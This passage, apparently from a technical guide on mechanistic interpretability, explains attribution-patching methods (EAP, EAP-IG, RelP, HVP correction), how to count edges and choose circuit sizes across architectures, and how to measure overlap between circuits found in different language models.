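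In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared more recent methods on the public test set, ranking nodes instead of edges. Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a ranking by corrupting everything outside the circuit, had a higher CPR than their own method, JuntaLearner, but mostly because its circuits exceeded the model's performance. They also summed 1 - CMD over 12 model-task pairs, so a perfect method would score 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution 1.0.

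Vaidyanathan and colleagues also point out that CPR and CMD give circuits with 1% to 2% of the model the same weight as circuits with 50% to 51%, a size at which nearly any ranking works. They propose a score that gives small circuits more weight. In their tests on attention heads across three models and five tasks, using signed rankings, EAP averaged 0.53 for faithfulness on this score and EAP-IG averaged 0.48. EAP-IG's lead over EAP on edges therefore may not carry over to heads.

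JuntaLearner corrupts sets of components together because redundancy like that in the two-edge example also occurs in trained models. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied ordinary patching to GPT-2 small's name-copying heads, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the primary heads only 0.14, because the backups take over when a primary head fails. When they held later components at their clean values to prevent this, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Ordinary patching ranks these heads in the wrong order, so a more accurate estimate of it would not have corrected the ranking.

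### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps EAP's three passes but replaces the gradient in the backward pass with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. To compute this coefficient, RelP treats some quantities as constants during the backward pass, including the attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalisation layer and part of each activation function. Where two signals multiply each other, RelP divides the credit equally between them.

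GELU, the activation function in many MLP blocks, shows why this can help. It multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = -0.75 the curve is almost flat, so the ordinary gradient is about 0.001. RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant, so it replaces the gradient with Φ(-0.75), which is about 0.23. If patching changes x from -0.75 to 1, the function's output rises by about 1.01. The estimated rise is about 0.001 with the gradient and 0.40 with RelP, which is still much too low but large enough to show that the component matters.

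Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared ordinary gradients and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was greatest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This is strong evidence that RelP scores nodes better on IOI, but it doesn't show how well RelP ranks edges on other tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies RelP to edges by substituting it for the gradients in MIB's versions of EAP and EAP-IG.

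RelP would also score both edges 0 in the two-edge example, because the product (1 - a)(1 - b) has a gradient of 0 at the clean point and dividing the credit equally between the two factors still leaves 0. RelP and EAP-IG can therefore return different circuits for the same model.

### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang asked why gradient estimates go wrong. Let δ be the change that patching makes to a component's activation, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activation, known as the Hessian. The Taylor expansion then continues:

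true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect using only the first-order term of its Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from omitting the second-order term, which depends on how the rest of the network responds to the change. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

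The full Hessian is too large to compute, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass can compute. This Hessian-vector product (HVP) correction takes about 2.8 times as long as ordinary attribution patching. When δ is large, one correction can overshoot, so a multi-step version divides the change into K smaller steps and corrects each one.

On IOI, for example, the duplicate-token head 4.11 in GPT-2 small had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a search for the top 20 heads would have missed it. The HVP correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

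The size of the correction relative to the original estimate also indicates which scores to distrust. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component where this ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%. But only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so the ratio is better for choosing which scores to recheck than for identifying errors.

Integrated gradients can also recover a head's exact effect if the researcher blends only that head's activation and takes enough steps. But this requires a separate run for each head. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task. EAP-IG avoids these separate runs by changing all the activations at once, so its scores also include interactions between components.

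On MIB's public test set, five-step HVP had a higher CPR and a lower CMD than both EAP and EAP-IG on five of six model-task pairs. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2 2B, where EAP-IG's CPR was 3.29 and five-step HVP's was 2.15. The HVP correction improves the estimate of the effect of patching one component at a time, so it cannot find redundant edges. In the two-edge example, the second derivative with respect to a alone is 0. The joint effect comes entirely from the mixed derivative with respect to a and b, which the correction leaves out.

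### When one model's scores are less accurate than another's

If attribution patching is less accurate on the target model than on the source, the search may miss more of the target's circuit and make two similar mechanisms look different. Zhang and Wang's results for IOI give some idea of the risk. Their error figure is the average error on the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Kendall's τ compares the rankings of all heads before any correction, and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

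| Model | Attribution patching error | One-step HVP error | Five-step HVP error | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 0.57 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 0.41 |

Before correction, the errors are fairly similar across models, but the rankings are not equally reliable. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching has a τ of 0.35, which means it puts about 68% of pairs of heads in the right order, compared with about 83% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting the scores can also make the models less comparable. Five-step HVP cuts GPT-2 small's error to a sixth. In Pythia-410M, it hardly reduces the error, and one-step HVP more than doubles it.

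The spread is wider on other tasks. On Greater-Than, the error before correction was 44.1% in GPT-2 small, 35.7% in Pythia-410M and 19.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. On factual completion, it ranged from 41.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 68.7% in Pythia-410M. These tasks used a random replacement token as the corruption, while IOI swapped the names, so comparisons between models on the same task are safer than comparisons between tasks.

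Unequal errors could reduce the measured overlap considerably. Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching recovered about 93% of the true top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small and 70% in Pythia-410M. Consider a case where the two models' true top tens correspond exactly and a researcher can match the heads perfectly. If the misses were independent and the wrongly included heads never matched, the two lists would share about 6.5 of 13.5 distinct heads, giving a Jaccard similarity of about 0.48 instead of the true value of 1. The recovery rates are also uncertain, since another ranking of GPT-2 small's heads, over 50 prompts, recovered only 80% of the top ten. Errors for edges could be larger or smaller than these errors for heads.

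The MIB scores seem to include a case where attribution error looks like a difference between circuits. Judged by EAP, Qwen-2.5 0.5B seems to have a much less compact IOI circuit than GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 0.26 against 1.20 and a CMD of 0.15 against 0.03. With EAP-IG, the CPR is 1.63 for Qwen and 1.85 for GPT-2, and the CMD is 0.02 and 0.03. The models and the task are the same, so most of the apparent difference came from EAP's failure on Qwen. A researcher can check for this by running exact activation patching on the same number of randomly chosen edges in each model and comparing how well the estimated scores agree with the true effects. The sample should also include some of the highest-scoring edges, since most edges have almost no effect on any one task.

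## Making the run on the target model comparable

Unequal attribution error can make the two circuits differ even where the models do not. The researcher's choices before and after the search can do the same, including choices about what counts as an edge, how many edges to keep, and which prompts and metric to use.

### Counting edges

Take a model with L layers of H heads, with layers numbered from 0, and give each head separate query, key and value inputs. The nodes that come before layer l are the input and the H + 1 components of each earlier layer, which makes 1 + l(H + 1). Each of them has 3H edges to the heads of layer l and one edge to its MLP block. The MLP block also receives the H heads of its own layer, and the output node receives the input and all L(H + 1) components. The total is

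E = (3H + 1)S + LH + L(H + 1) + 1, where S = L + (H + 1)L(L - 1)/2

S is the number of earlier nodes, summed over all layers. For GPT-2 small, S = 12 + 13 × 66 = 870, so E = 37 × 870 + 144 + 156 + 1 = 32,491, the figure Hanna and colleagues report.

The number of edges depends on the architecture. In GPT-2, the MLP block reads the residual stream after the heads of its layer have written to it. Pythia models run the two in parallel, so the LH edges from heads to the MLP block of the same layer do not exist. Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, but 144 fewer edges, or 32,347. An EAP program written for GPT-2's layout could still run on Pythia without an error and score these missing edges. It would multiply a head's change in output by the gradient at the MLP block's input, and both exist in Pythia.

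Many newer models share keys and values among heads. Llama-3.2-3B has 24 query heads in each of its 28 layers but only 8 key-value heads, so three query heads use the same key and value. If the graph has G key-value heads per layer, each layer has H + 2G + 1 places that receive input, and this replaces 3H + 1 in the formula. Counting a shared key or value once per group instead of once per head removes 44% of the edges:

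| Model | How the graph treats inputs | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | separate query, key and value | 32,491 |
| Pythia-160M | separate, parallel layers | 32,347 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | separate, keys and values counted per head | 693,267 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | separate, keys and values counted per group | 389,971 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | one input per head | 238,323 |

A circuit with 100 edges into queries, 100 into shared keys and 100 into shared values has 300 edges in the grouped graph. If all three heads in each group need those keys and values, the same mechanism has 700 edges in the ungrouped graph. The ungrouped graph also lets an experimenter corrupt a key for one head and leave it clean for the other two, which can never happen in the model itself. This helps identify which head relies on the key, but it is a different experiment from corrupting the key for all three heads.

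Published edge counts can show which graph a study used. Bayat Makou and colleagues reported 1,324 edges for Pythia-70M and 10,009 for Pythia-1B, which match the formula only with parallel layers and a single input per head. With separate inputs, Pythia-70M would have 3,580 edges. The share of edges in one of their circuits is therefore not comparable with a share from a study that separates the inputs.

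### When a block normalises its output

Gemma 2 violates the graph's assumption that a head's output goes into the residual stream unchanged. The model sums the outputs of a layer's heads, divides the sum by its root mean square, and multiplies it by learned weights before adding it to the stream, so each head's contribution depends on the other heads in the layer.

For example, two heads in a two-dimensional model whose learned weights are all 1 might output (7, 0) and (0, 1) on the clean prompt. The root mean square of their sum is 5, so the second head contributes (0, 1)/5 = (0, 0.2). On the corrupted prompt, the first head outputs (1, 0) instead. The root mean square of the new sum is 1, so the second head contributes (0, 1). The second head's contribution is five times as large, although its output has not changed.

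The researcher has to decide which of these vectors is the head's output. If it is the vector before normalisation, patching an edge no longer means adding z' - z to the receiver's input, and the ordinary EAP formula gives wrong scores. If it is the contribution after normalisation, the edges add up correctly again, but the second head now appears to respond to the corruption and may enter the circuit because of what the first head did. Fixing the divisor at its clean value prevents this, but corrupting every head then no longer reproduces the corrupted run. All three definitions are equivalent in GPT-2 small, so a study of that model does not need to specify which one it uses. The MLP block in Gemma 2 also has its own normalisation, but this does not cause the same problem because only one component passes through it.

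Current software can represent most of these designs. TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing a model's activations, has options to compute each head's inputs and output separately, but both are off by default to save memory. *HookedTransformer.py* (2026), the library's main model file, raises an error if a researcher tries to patch these activations without turning the options on. For models with shared keys and values, TransformerLens uses one key and one value per group unless the researcher sets it to ungroup them. It also has a setting for parallel layers. Penzai, another library, has settings for normalisation after the attention and feedforward blocks. These options determine which activations a researcher can reach, but the circuit-discovery program still has to define the right edges. Comparing the program's edge count with the formula is a quick check, though it will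 not reveal a mistake about normalisation.

### Choosing how many edges to keep

To turn a ranking of edges into a circuit, the researcher has to choose a cutoff. Three rules are common: keep the same number of edges in both models, keep the same fraction of edges, or keep the smallest circuit that reaches a set level of faithfulness. These rules can lead to opposite conclusions. The figures below are invented, for a source model with 30,000 edges and a target model with 300,000.

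| Edges kept | Share of source | Source faithfulness | Share of target | Target faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.70 | 0.1% | 0.55 |
| 600 | 2% | 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.75 |
| 1,200 | 4% | 0.90 | 0.4% | 0.85 |
| 3,000 | 10% | 0.95 | 1% | 0.92 |

When both circuits have 300 edges, the source model's circuit is more faithful, and the target model seems to spread the task over more connections. When each circuit has 1% of its model's edges, the target's is more faithful because it has ten times as many edges. To reach a faithfulness of 0.85, the source needs 600 edges and the target needs 1,200, which is twice as many edges but a fifth as large a share of the model's total.

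Requiring both circuits to reach the same faithfulness is usually the best basis for comparing mechanisms, since they then account for a similar part of the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues used 85% when they compared circuits for different tasks, and Tigges and colleagues used 80% across the Pythia models. Keeping an equal share of each model's edges is the hardest rule to justify across architectures, because the total number of edges depends on choices such as whether to group keys and values. Keeping an equal number of edges avoids that problem, but it may cut off part of a larger circuit.

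The threshold is still arbitrary, and faithfulness does not always rise steadily as edges are added. Hanna and colleagues saw a spike in the faithfulness of EAP's circuits on IOI. A binary search for the smallest adequate circuit is reliable only if faithfulness rises steadily. Otherwise, it can miss a smaller adequate circuit. It is safer to measure faithfulness across the full range of circuit sizes. MIB does this at nine sizes, which Arad and colleagues list as 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the graph. A researcher can then apply all three rules and see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of rule. Percentages alone are too coarse for small models, since 0.1% of the 3,580 edges in Pythia-70M is about four edges.

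The researcher should also count edges after pruning, because pruning can remove different numbers of edges from circuits that started at the same size. When Hanna and colleagues selected 1,000 edges with each method for subject–verb agreement, pruning left 807 for EAP, 916 for EAP-IG and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence.

Converting nodes into edges also creates false differences. MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so an early node adds more to a circuit's size than a late one. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9, which copies names, has 76 outgoing edges: one to the MLP block in its own layer, 37 to each of the two later layers and one to the output. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6, which copied names for part of training, has 260, more than three times as many, only because it is earlier in the model.

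### The same method, metric and prompts

Hanna and colleagues found a third form of EAP-IG in AutoCircuit's code, which blends every node's current output with its corrupted output at the same time. Its circuits were less faithful than those from the version that blends inputs on every task they tested except IOI, so both models need the same version of EAP-IG. Changing the attribution method may also affect some components more than others. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared its component rankings with those of older methods on MIB's tasks and found that MLP blocks drove the disagreement.

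Like KL divergence, the probability difference between answers depends on how confident the model is. With only two possible answers, it falls by about 0.02 when the logit difference drops from 5 to 4, but by 0.46 when the logit difference drops from 1 to 0. Hanna and colleagues avoided using probability difference for tasks with one right answer, partly because earlier work had found that it can hide components that lower performance. For those tasks, logit difference is the better metric for both models.

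Even with identical prompts and an identical threshold, the corruption can make the test harder for one model than for the other. Hanna and colleagues measured gender bias in GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The nurse said that", using the logit of the stereotyped pronoun minus that of the other. The corrupted prompts replaced the profession with "man" or "woman" so that the opposite pronoun became more likely. The metric averaged 0.88 on clean prompts and -3.22 on corrupted ones. A circuit with no preference for either pronoun would therefore have a faithfulness of

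(0 + 3.22) / (0.88 + 3.22) = 0.79

To reach 85% faithfulness, a circuit in the source model needs a logit difference of only 0.27, less than a third of the model's own. If the target model averages 3.22 on the clean prompts and -3.22 on the corrupted ones, its circuit needs 2.25, which is 70% of the model's own. The source's circuit could therefore pass while leaving out most of what produces the bias, but the target's could not. Reporting the unnormalised metric alongside the faithfulness would show this difference.

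The number of prompts affects how noisy the scores are. Tigges and colleagues used 70 prompts for IOI and found that larger sets did not give significantly better results. Hanna and colleagues used 1,000 for GPT-2 small but, to save compute, evaluated faithfulness on only 100 per task for the larger GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. If prompts are independent, the random error in an average score shrinks with the square root of their number, so scores from 100 prompts are about 3.2 times as noisy as scores from 1,000. If only the target were run on the smaller set, edges near the cut-off would swap ranks more often there than in the source. If running the full set on the target takes too much compute, the researcher can also run the source on the smaller set.

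Prompts may also need rebuilding for a new tokenizer, because a name that is a single token in one model can be several in another. By default, TransformerLens adds a start token to each prompt, even for models trained without one, because inactive heads tend to attend to the first position. This setting can change what heads do and shift every token position by one, so it should be recorded for both runs.

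### Whether the target can do the task

A circuit search returns a ranking of edges even if the model cannot do the task. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are generally not meaningful. They left Pythia-70M out of their analysis of the IOI algorithm because it never learned the task.

A circuit's faithfulness is also harder to measure when the model is weak at the task. On IOI, Hanna and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so an error of 0.1 in the circuit's logit difference changes its faithfulness by about 0.03. If the target model's logit differences were 0.40 and 0.03, the same error would change faithfulness by 0.27, and the circuit might reach an 85% threshold on one set of prompts but miss it on another.

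MIB's minimum accuracy of 75% excludes the worst cases, but two models above it can still fail on different prompts. Filtering each model's prompts separately means the two searches run on different data. Hanna and colleagues, for example, kept only the 198 category prompts on which GPT-2 small had a probability difference of at least 0.1. For a comparison, it would be better to keep only the prompts that both models pass. This favours easy prompts, so the researcher should also report how many prompts the filter removed and repeat the test without it.

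### A procedure for the rerun

1. Define the graph for both models before searching. State whether heads have separate query, key and value inputs, how shared keys and values count, whether layers are parallel and what a node's output means if normalisation follows it. Check the software's edge count against the formula.
2. Build prompts that work with both tokenizers, and fix the corrupted partner of each clean prompt. Set some prompts aside for testing. MIB's private IOI test set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test sets, which is a stricter test than new sentences with the same names.
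3. Run both intact models on the clean and corrupted prompts. Record their accuracy and average metric, and keep the prompts that both models pass. If the target cannot do the task reliably, stop here.
4. Rerun the source in the software chosen for the target, even if a published circuit exists. Use the same search method, metric, type of ablation, number of prompts and number of integration steps in both models.
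5. Measure the exact effects of a sample of edges in each model, as a check on attribution error.
6. Select circuits with the same rule and prune them in the same way. Measure faithfulness on the prompts set aside, at several sizes, and compare the models by number of edges, by share and at a set faithfulness. Keep the evaluation the same too, including whether it is edge-level or source-level.
7. Repeat the search on the source with new random seeds and a new sample of prompts. A difference between the models means little if two runs on the source differ by as much.
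8. Publish the signed score of every edge, not only the edges selected, with the graph definition, the prompts, the software version and settings, the thresholds, the random seeds and the rule for breaking ties. Include the intact models' clean and corrupted scores, the edge counts before and after pruning, and the full faithfulness curves. Arad and colleagues needed only one file of scores for each model and task to construct circuits of all nine sizes, whereas participants who submitted yes-or-no lists had to provide one for each size. Hanna and colleagues also encourage publishing scores, because a later comparison could then give more weight to the edges that matter most. For ACDC, which does not score every edge, publish the order of visits and the measured change in divergence at each step.

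## Overlap of nodes and edges

The simplest way to compare the two circuits is to count the nodes and edges they share. Because attention head numbers are arbitrary, this count is meaningful only if both circuits come from the same set of components. Even then, two circuits can share many nodes and edges by chance.

### Counting shared parts

Let A and B be the sets of nodes in two circuits, or their sets of edges. Jaccard similarity is also known as intersection over union (IoU). Intersection over minimum (IoM) instead divides the number of shared items by the size of the smaller set:

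IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

IoM = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Node IoU and edge IoU can differ considerably. Suppose heads 5.1 and 8.6 in one circuit both read from the input and write to the output, which takes four edges. In the other circuit, head 5.1 reads from the input and feeds head 8.6, which writes to the output. Both circuits use the same nodes, so the node IoU is 1. They share two of their five distinct edges, so the edge IoU is 0.4.

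IoU also depends on circuit size. If a 100-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 400-edge one, the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25, and the IoM is 1. Two 250-edge circuits that share 100 edges also have an IoU of 0.25, but their IoM is 0.4. Reporting both measures with the circuit sizes distinguishes these cases.

Hanna and colleagues also use recall, the share of one circuit's items that the other contains. In the nested example, the large circuit contains all of the small one, and the small circuit contains a quarter of the large one, so the recalls are 1 and 0.25. IoM is always the larger of the two recalls.

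Top-n overlap compares edge rankings instead of finished circuits. It takes the n highest-ranked edges in each model and divides the number of shared edges by n. This removes the effect of circuit size, but the result rises to 1 as n approaches the number of edges in the whole graph, so it is most informative when n is small. For two sets of equal size, a shared fraction s corresponds to an IoU of s/(2 - s). Two such circuits that share two thirds of their edges have an IoU of 0.5, which can sound like less agreement than there is.

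### Which models have components in common

All these measures require both circuits to be drawn from the same set of components. This holds for two circuits from one model. It also holds for circuits from two checkpoints of one training run, or from a model and its fine-tuned version, because further training changes the weights without renumbering the heads.

Models trained independently do not meet the condition, even if they have the same shape. For example, shuffling the heads within each layer of a copy of GPT-2 small leaves its function unchanged. If the original's circuit has two of the 12 heads in every layer, so does the copy's, but their numbers are now random. On average, 2 × 2/12, or a third of a head, matches in each layer. Over 12 layers, the circuits appear to share 4 of their 24 heads, which gives an IoU of about 0.09 instead of the correct value of 1.

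Adding the MLP blocks raises the IoU, but the score still cannot distinguish an identical mechanism from an unrelated one. Each layer has only one MLP block, so shuffling the heads leaves its address unchanged. If both circuits also include all 12 MLP blocks, they share 16 of 56 distinct nodes, and the IoU rises to 0.29. A model whose heads worked quite differently would get the same score on average, provided its circuit also had every MLP block and two heads per layer.

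### How much overlap chance produces

If two random circuits each contain a fraction p of the available components, their IoU will be about p/(2 - p). GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks. Two random sets of 80 would share about 41 of them, for an IoU of about 0.34. Two random sets of 1,000 of its 32,491 edges would share about 31, for an IoU of about 0.016. An IoU of 0.34 would therefore be no better than chance for these nodes but far above chance for these edges. The expected IoM of two random circuits is the larger circuit's share of the graph, which is 0.51 for the two sets of 80 nodes.

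The hypergeometric test gives the probability that random circuits of the same sizes would overlap at least as much as the real ones. Let N be the number of components in the model, and let the two circuits contain n and K of them. The probability of sharing exactly k is

C(K, k) × C(N - K, n - k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up this probability for the observed k and every larger value gives the p-value. Hanna and colleagues treat an overlap as significant if the p-value is below 0.01. Two 80-node circuits in GPT-2 small would have to share 49 nodes to pass, an IoU of 0.44. Two 1,000-edge circuits would have to share only 45 edges, an IoU of 0.023. Circuits that differ in more than 95% of their edges can therefore have a significant overlap. The shuffled copy of GPT-2 small would pass too, with its 16 shared nodes out of 36, because of the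 MLP blocks.

Some papers report overlap as a multiple of chance. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares ACDC with two gradient-based methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and finds that edge overlap is low but 6.6 to 24.5 times a random baseline. Such multiples are hard to compare between nodes and edges. If the IoU expected by chance is 0.34 for nodes and 0.016 for edges, identical circuits score 2.9 times chance on nodes and about 64 times chance on edges. Dividing (IoU - chance) by (1 - chance) puts both on a scale where 0 is chance overlap and 1 is identical circuits. With these chance values, a node IoU of 0.6 and an edge IoU of 0.4 both become 0.39.

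Uniform chance is also too weak a baseline, because some components appear in circuits for almost any task. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to find the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks for each prompt, and kept those that appeared for at least half of a task's prompts. Random sets of about that size would have an IoU of about 0.05, but circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56. Most of the shared components were MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the nodes but made up as much as 41% of a circuit. In the two Gemma 2 models, they made up well over 90%.

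A node IoU of 0.5 between a model and its fine-tuned version could come entirely from MLP blocks that circuits usually contain. One stricter baseline is the overlap between random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks in each layer as the real circuits. Another is the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks. Changing the search method can reduce overlap more than changing the task. For the same task in the same model, Li and Subramani's circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average IoU of only 0.23.

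### Whether overlap predicts shared function

Hanna and colleagues tested whether circuits that share more parts can also do each other's tasks. They took nine tasks in GPT-2 small and, for each, the smallest circuit they had found with at least 85% faithfulness. They measured the overlap between every pair of circuits, then ran each circuit on the other tasks and recorded its faithfulness relative to that of the task's own circuit. Three of the nine tasks were closely related to others, such as naming a country's capital instead of a capital's country, because without related tasks there might have been no successful transfers to predict.

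Overlap correlated strongly with cross-task faithfulness, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. A linear fit on node overlap explained 74% of the variation in faithfulness, and adding edge overlap did not improve the fit. On one reading, overlap is a useful first check. Most unrelated pairs had an edge IoU of 0.05 to 0.15 and almost no cross-task faithfulness, while the Greater-Than variants had node IoUs of at least 0.6 and transferred well.

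Hanna and colleagues are more cautious, because moderate overlap predicts little about how well one task's circuit works on another. The circuits for naming a word's category (Hypernymy) and naming a capital's country (Capital-Country) have a node IoU of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.20 on Hypernymy. IoU is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction in both directions. The best single prediction for this pair, about 0.4, is off by 0.2 each way. Two of the Greater-Than variants have a similar node IoU, 0.64, but their circuits transfer well in both directions.

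The correlation can be high despite this failure, because a few closely related pairs and many unrelated ones are enough to produce it, even if overlap is uninformative about the pairs in between. Recall, which does depend on the direction of comparison, helped only partly. It showed that the large Hypernymy circuit covers many of the others, but it overestimated the similarity between Hypernymy and the Greater-Than tasks. IoM has the same weakness, since a large enough circuit contains most of any smaller one.

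Overlap can also mislead when both circuits are for the same task. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manual circuit. Its faithfulness was 0% on IOI and 51% on Greater-Than. Node overlap does not show whether the necessary edges are present, and measuring edge overlap does not fully solve this. On subject–verb agreement, at about 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the circuit from exact patching than EAP-IG's did, in both nodes and edges. EAP's circuit was still much less faithful than EAP-IG's, probably because it was missing the edge into the first MLP block.

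Newer models show a similar pattern. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using EAP-IG and the top 5% of edges. They counted a circuit as transferring if its faithfulness on the other variant was as good as that of the other variant's own circuit, within noise.

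| Outcome | Pairs | Median edge IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transferred | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transferred | 7 | 0.45 |

Two random circuits of this size would have an IoU of about 0.026, so even the pairs that transferred in neither direction shared far more edges than expected by chance. Median IoU does not distinguish pairs that transferred in both directions from pairs that transferred in only one.

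Rai and colleagues also found a case where overlap was more informative. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a list of objects in boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. Circuits for neighbouring positions in the list had IoUs of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth positions had an IoU of 0.41. Transfer also weakened with distance. The first position's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts for the eighth position. Overlap can therefore reflect a gradual change across a series of related circuits, even though it is unreliable for judging one pair.

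### A model and its fine-tuned version

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same components, so the overlap between their circuits is meaningful. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) made this comparison for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with its instruction-tuned version. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a low or high number in an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine. In the matching prompts, a string of X's replaced the number. The metric was the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the option that matched the irrelevant number.

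Owusu and colleagues ranked edges with EAP-IG and kept the top 5%. The base and instruction-tuned circuits shared about two thirds of their edges, with IoUs of 0.47 to 0.49. Within each model, the circuits for low and high numbers overlapped only slightly more, with IoUs of 0.49 to 0.55.

Despite these similar figures, swapping circuits within a model and between models could have very different effects. Within a model, the circuits for low and high numbers were nearly interchangeable. Swapping them changed the area under the faithfulness curve by at most about 0.04. Between the base and instruction-tuned models, the effect depended on the prompts. With low numbers, Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 0.917 with its own top 5% of edges, but only 0.291 with the edges that ranked highest in the instruction-tuned version. With high numbers, circuits often transferred between the models almost as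 well as within one.

An IoU of about 0.5 does not show whether fine-tuning preserved a circuit. The transfer test is more informative and adds little work, because the researcher already has both rankings. It keeps in one model the edges that the search selected in the other, so it still needs a set of components common to both models.

### Giving important edges more weight

IoU counts every edge equally, although leaving out one crucial edge can damage a circuit more than leaving out fifty minor ones. Hanna and colleagues suggest that a weighted graph edit distance might avoid this problem. According to the textbook *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023), the ordinary graph edit distance depends on how many nodes and edges each graph has and how many they share. The weighted version adds a term for differences in weight on the shared edges. For circuits, the weights would be the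 edge scores.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, have since built distances of this kind from EAP scores. One is based on a weighted IoU. For each edge in either circuit, let a and b be its scores in the two circuits, with 0 if the edge is absent. The weighted IoU is

Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b)

Suppose circuit A has one edge with a score of 1 and two with scores of 0.1. Circuit B shares A's strong edge and one of its weak edges, and has one other weak edge. Circuit C shares both of A's weak edges but has a different strong edge. A and B share two of their four distinct edges, as do A and C, so both pairs have an ordinary IoU of 0.5. The weighted IoU is 1.1/1.3, or 0.85, for A and B, but 0.2/2.2, or 0.09, for A and C.

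Lei and colleagues also define a weighted edit distance, Σ|a - b| / Σ max(a, b). Since |a - b| is the larger number minus the smaller, this distance equals 1 minus the weighted IoU, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The two measures therefore should not count as separate evidence.

To test the distances, Lei and colleagues found circuits for different patterns of logical inference in Qwen-2.5-3B. They fine-tuned the model on one pattern at a time and measured how much its accuracy on the others changed. The closer two circuits were, the more training on one pattern changed accuracy on the other. This held for every distance and across random seeds and subsets of the data, which suggests that weighted overlap at least partly reflects function. But all the distances used weights, so the experiment does not show whether weighting improves on plain IoU. It also did not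 test cross-task faithfulness, which for Hypernymy and Capital-Country was 0.61 in one direction and 0.20 in the other. A symmetric distance could not predict both scores because it gives the same value in each direction.

A difference in scale between two models' edge scores can lower their weighted IoU. If every edge score in a fine-tuned model were twice the score in the base model, the weighted IoU would be 0.5, even though the edges and their relative importance were identical. Dividing each model's scores by their total removes this difference.

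Lei and colleagues' remaining measure, an optimal-transport distance, already includes this step. It assigns a penalty to each pair of edges, then finds the lowest total penalty for moving the weight on one circuit's edges onto the other's. The penalty can depend on features such as layer and component type, so the circuits need not share any edges. Lei and colleagues used the measure within one model, but with a penalty that ignores head numbers it could also compare separately trained models. The result would then depend heavily on the chosen penalties.

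### Agreement that comes from ties

Software can also create overlap unrelated to either model. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained eight-layer transformers with 128 heads per layer to predict the next step of short logic proofs. Some models were dense, meaning all their weights could be non-zero, and others were sparse, with a fixed share of the weights held at zero during training. Sheng and Fu ranked the heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through each one, then compared the top ten in a dense model with those in a 75% sparse model.

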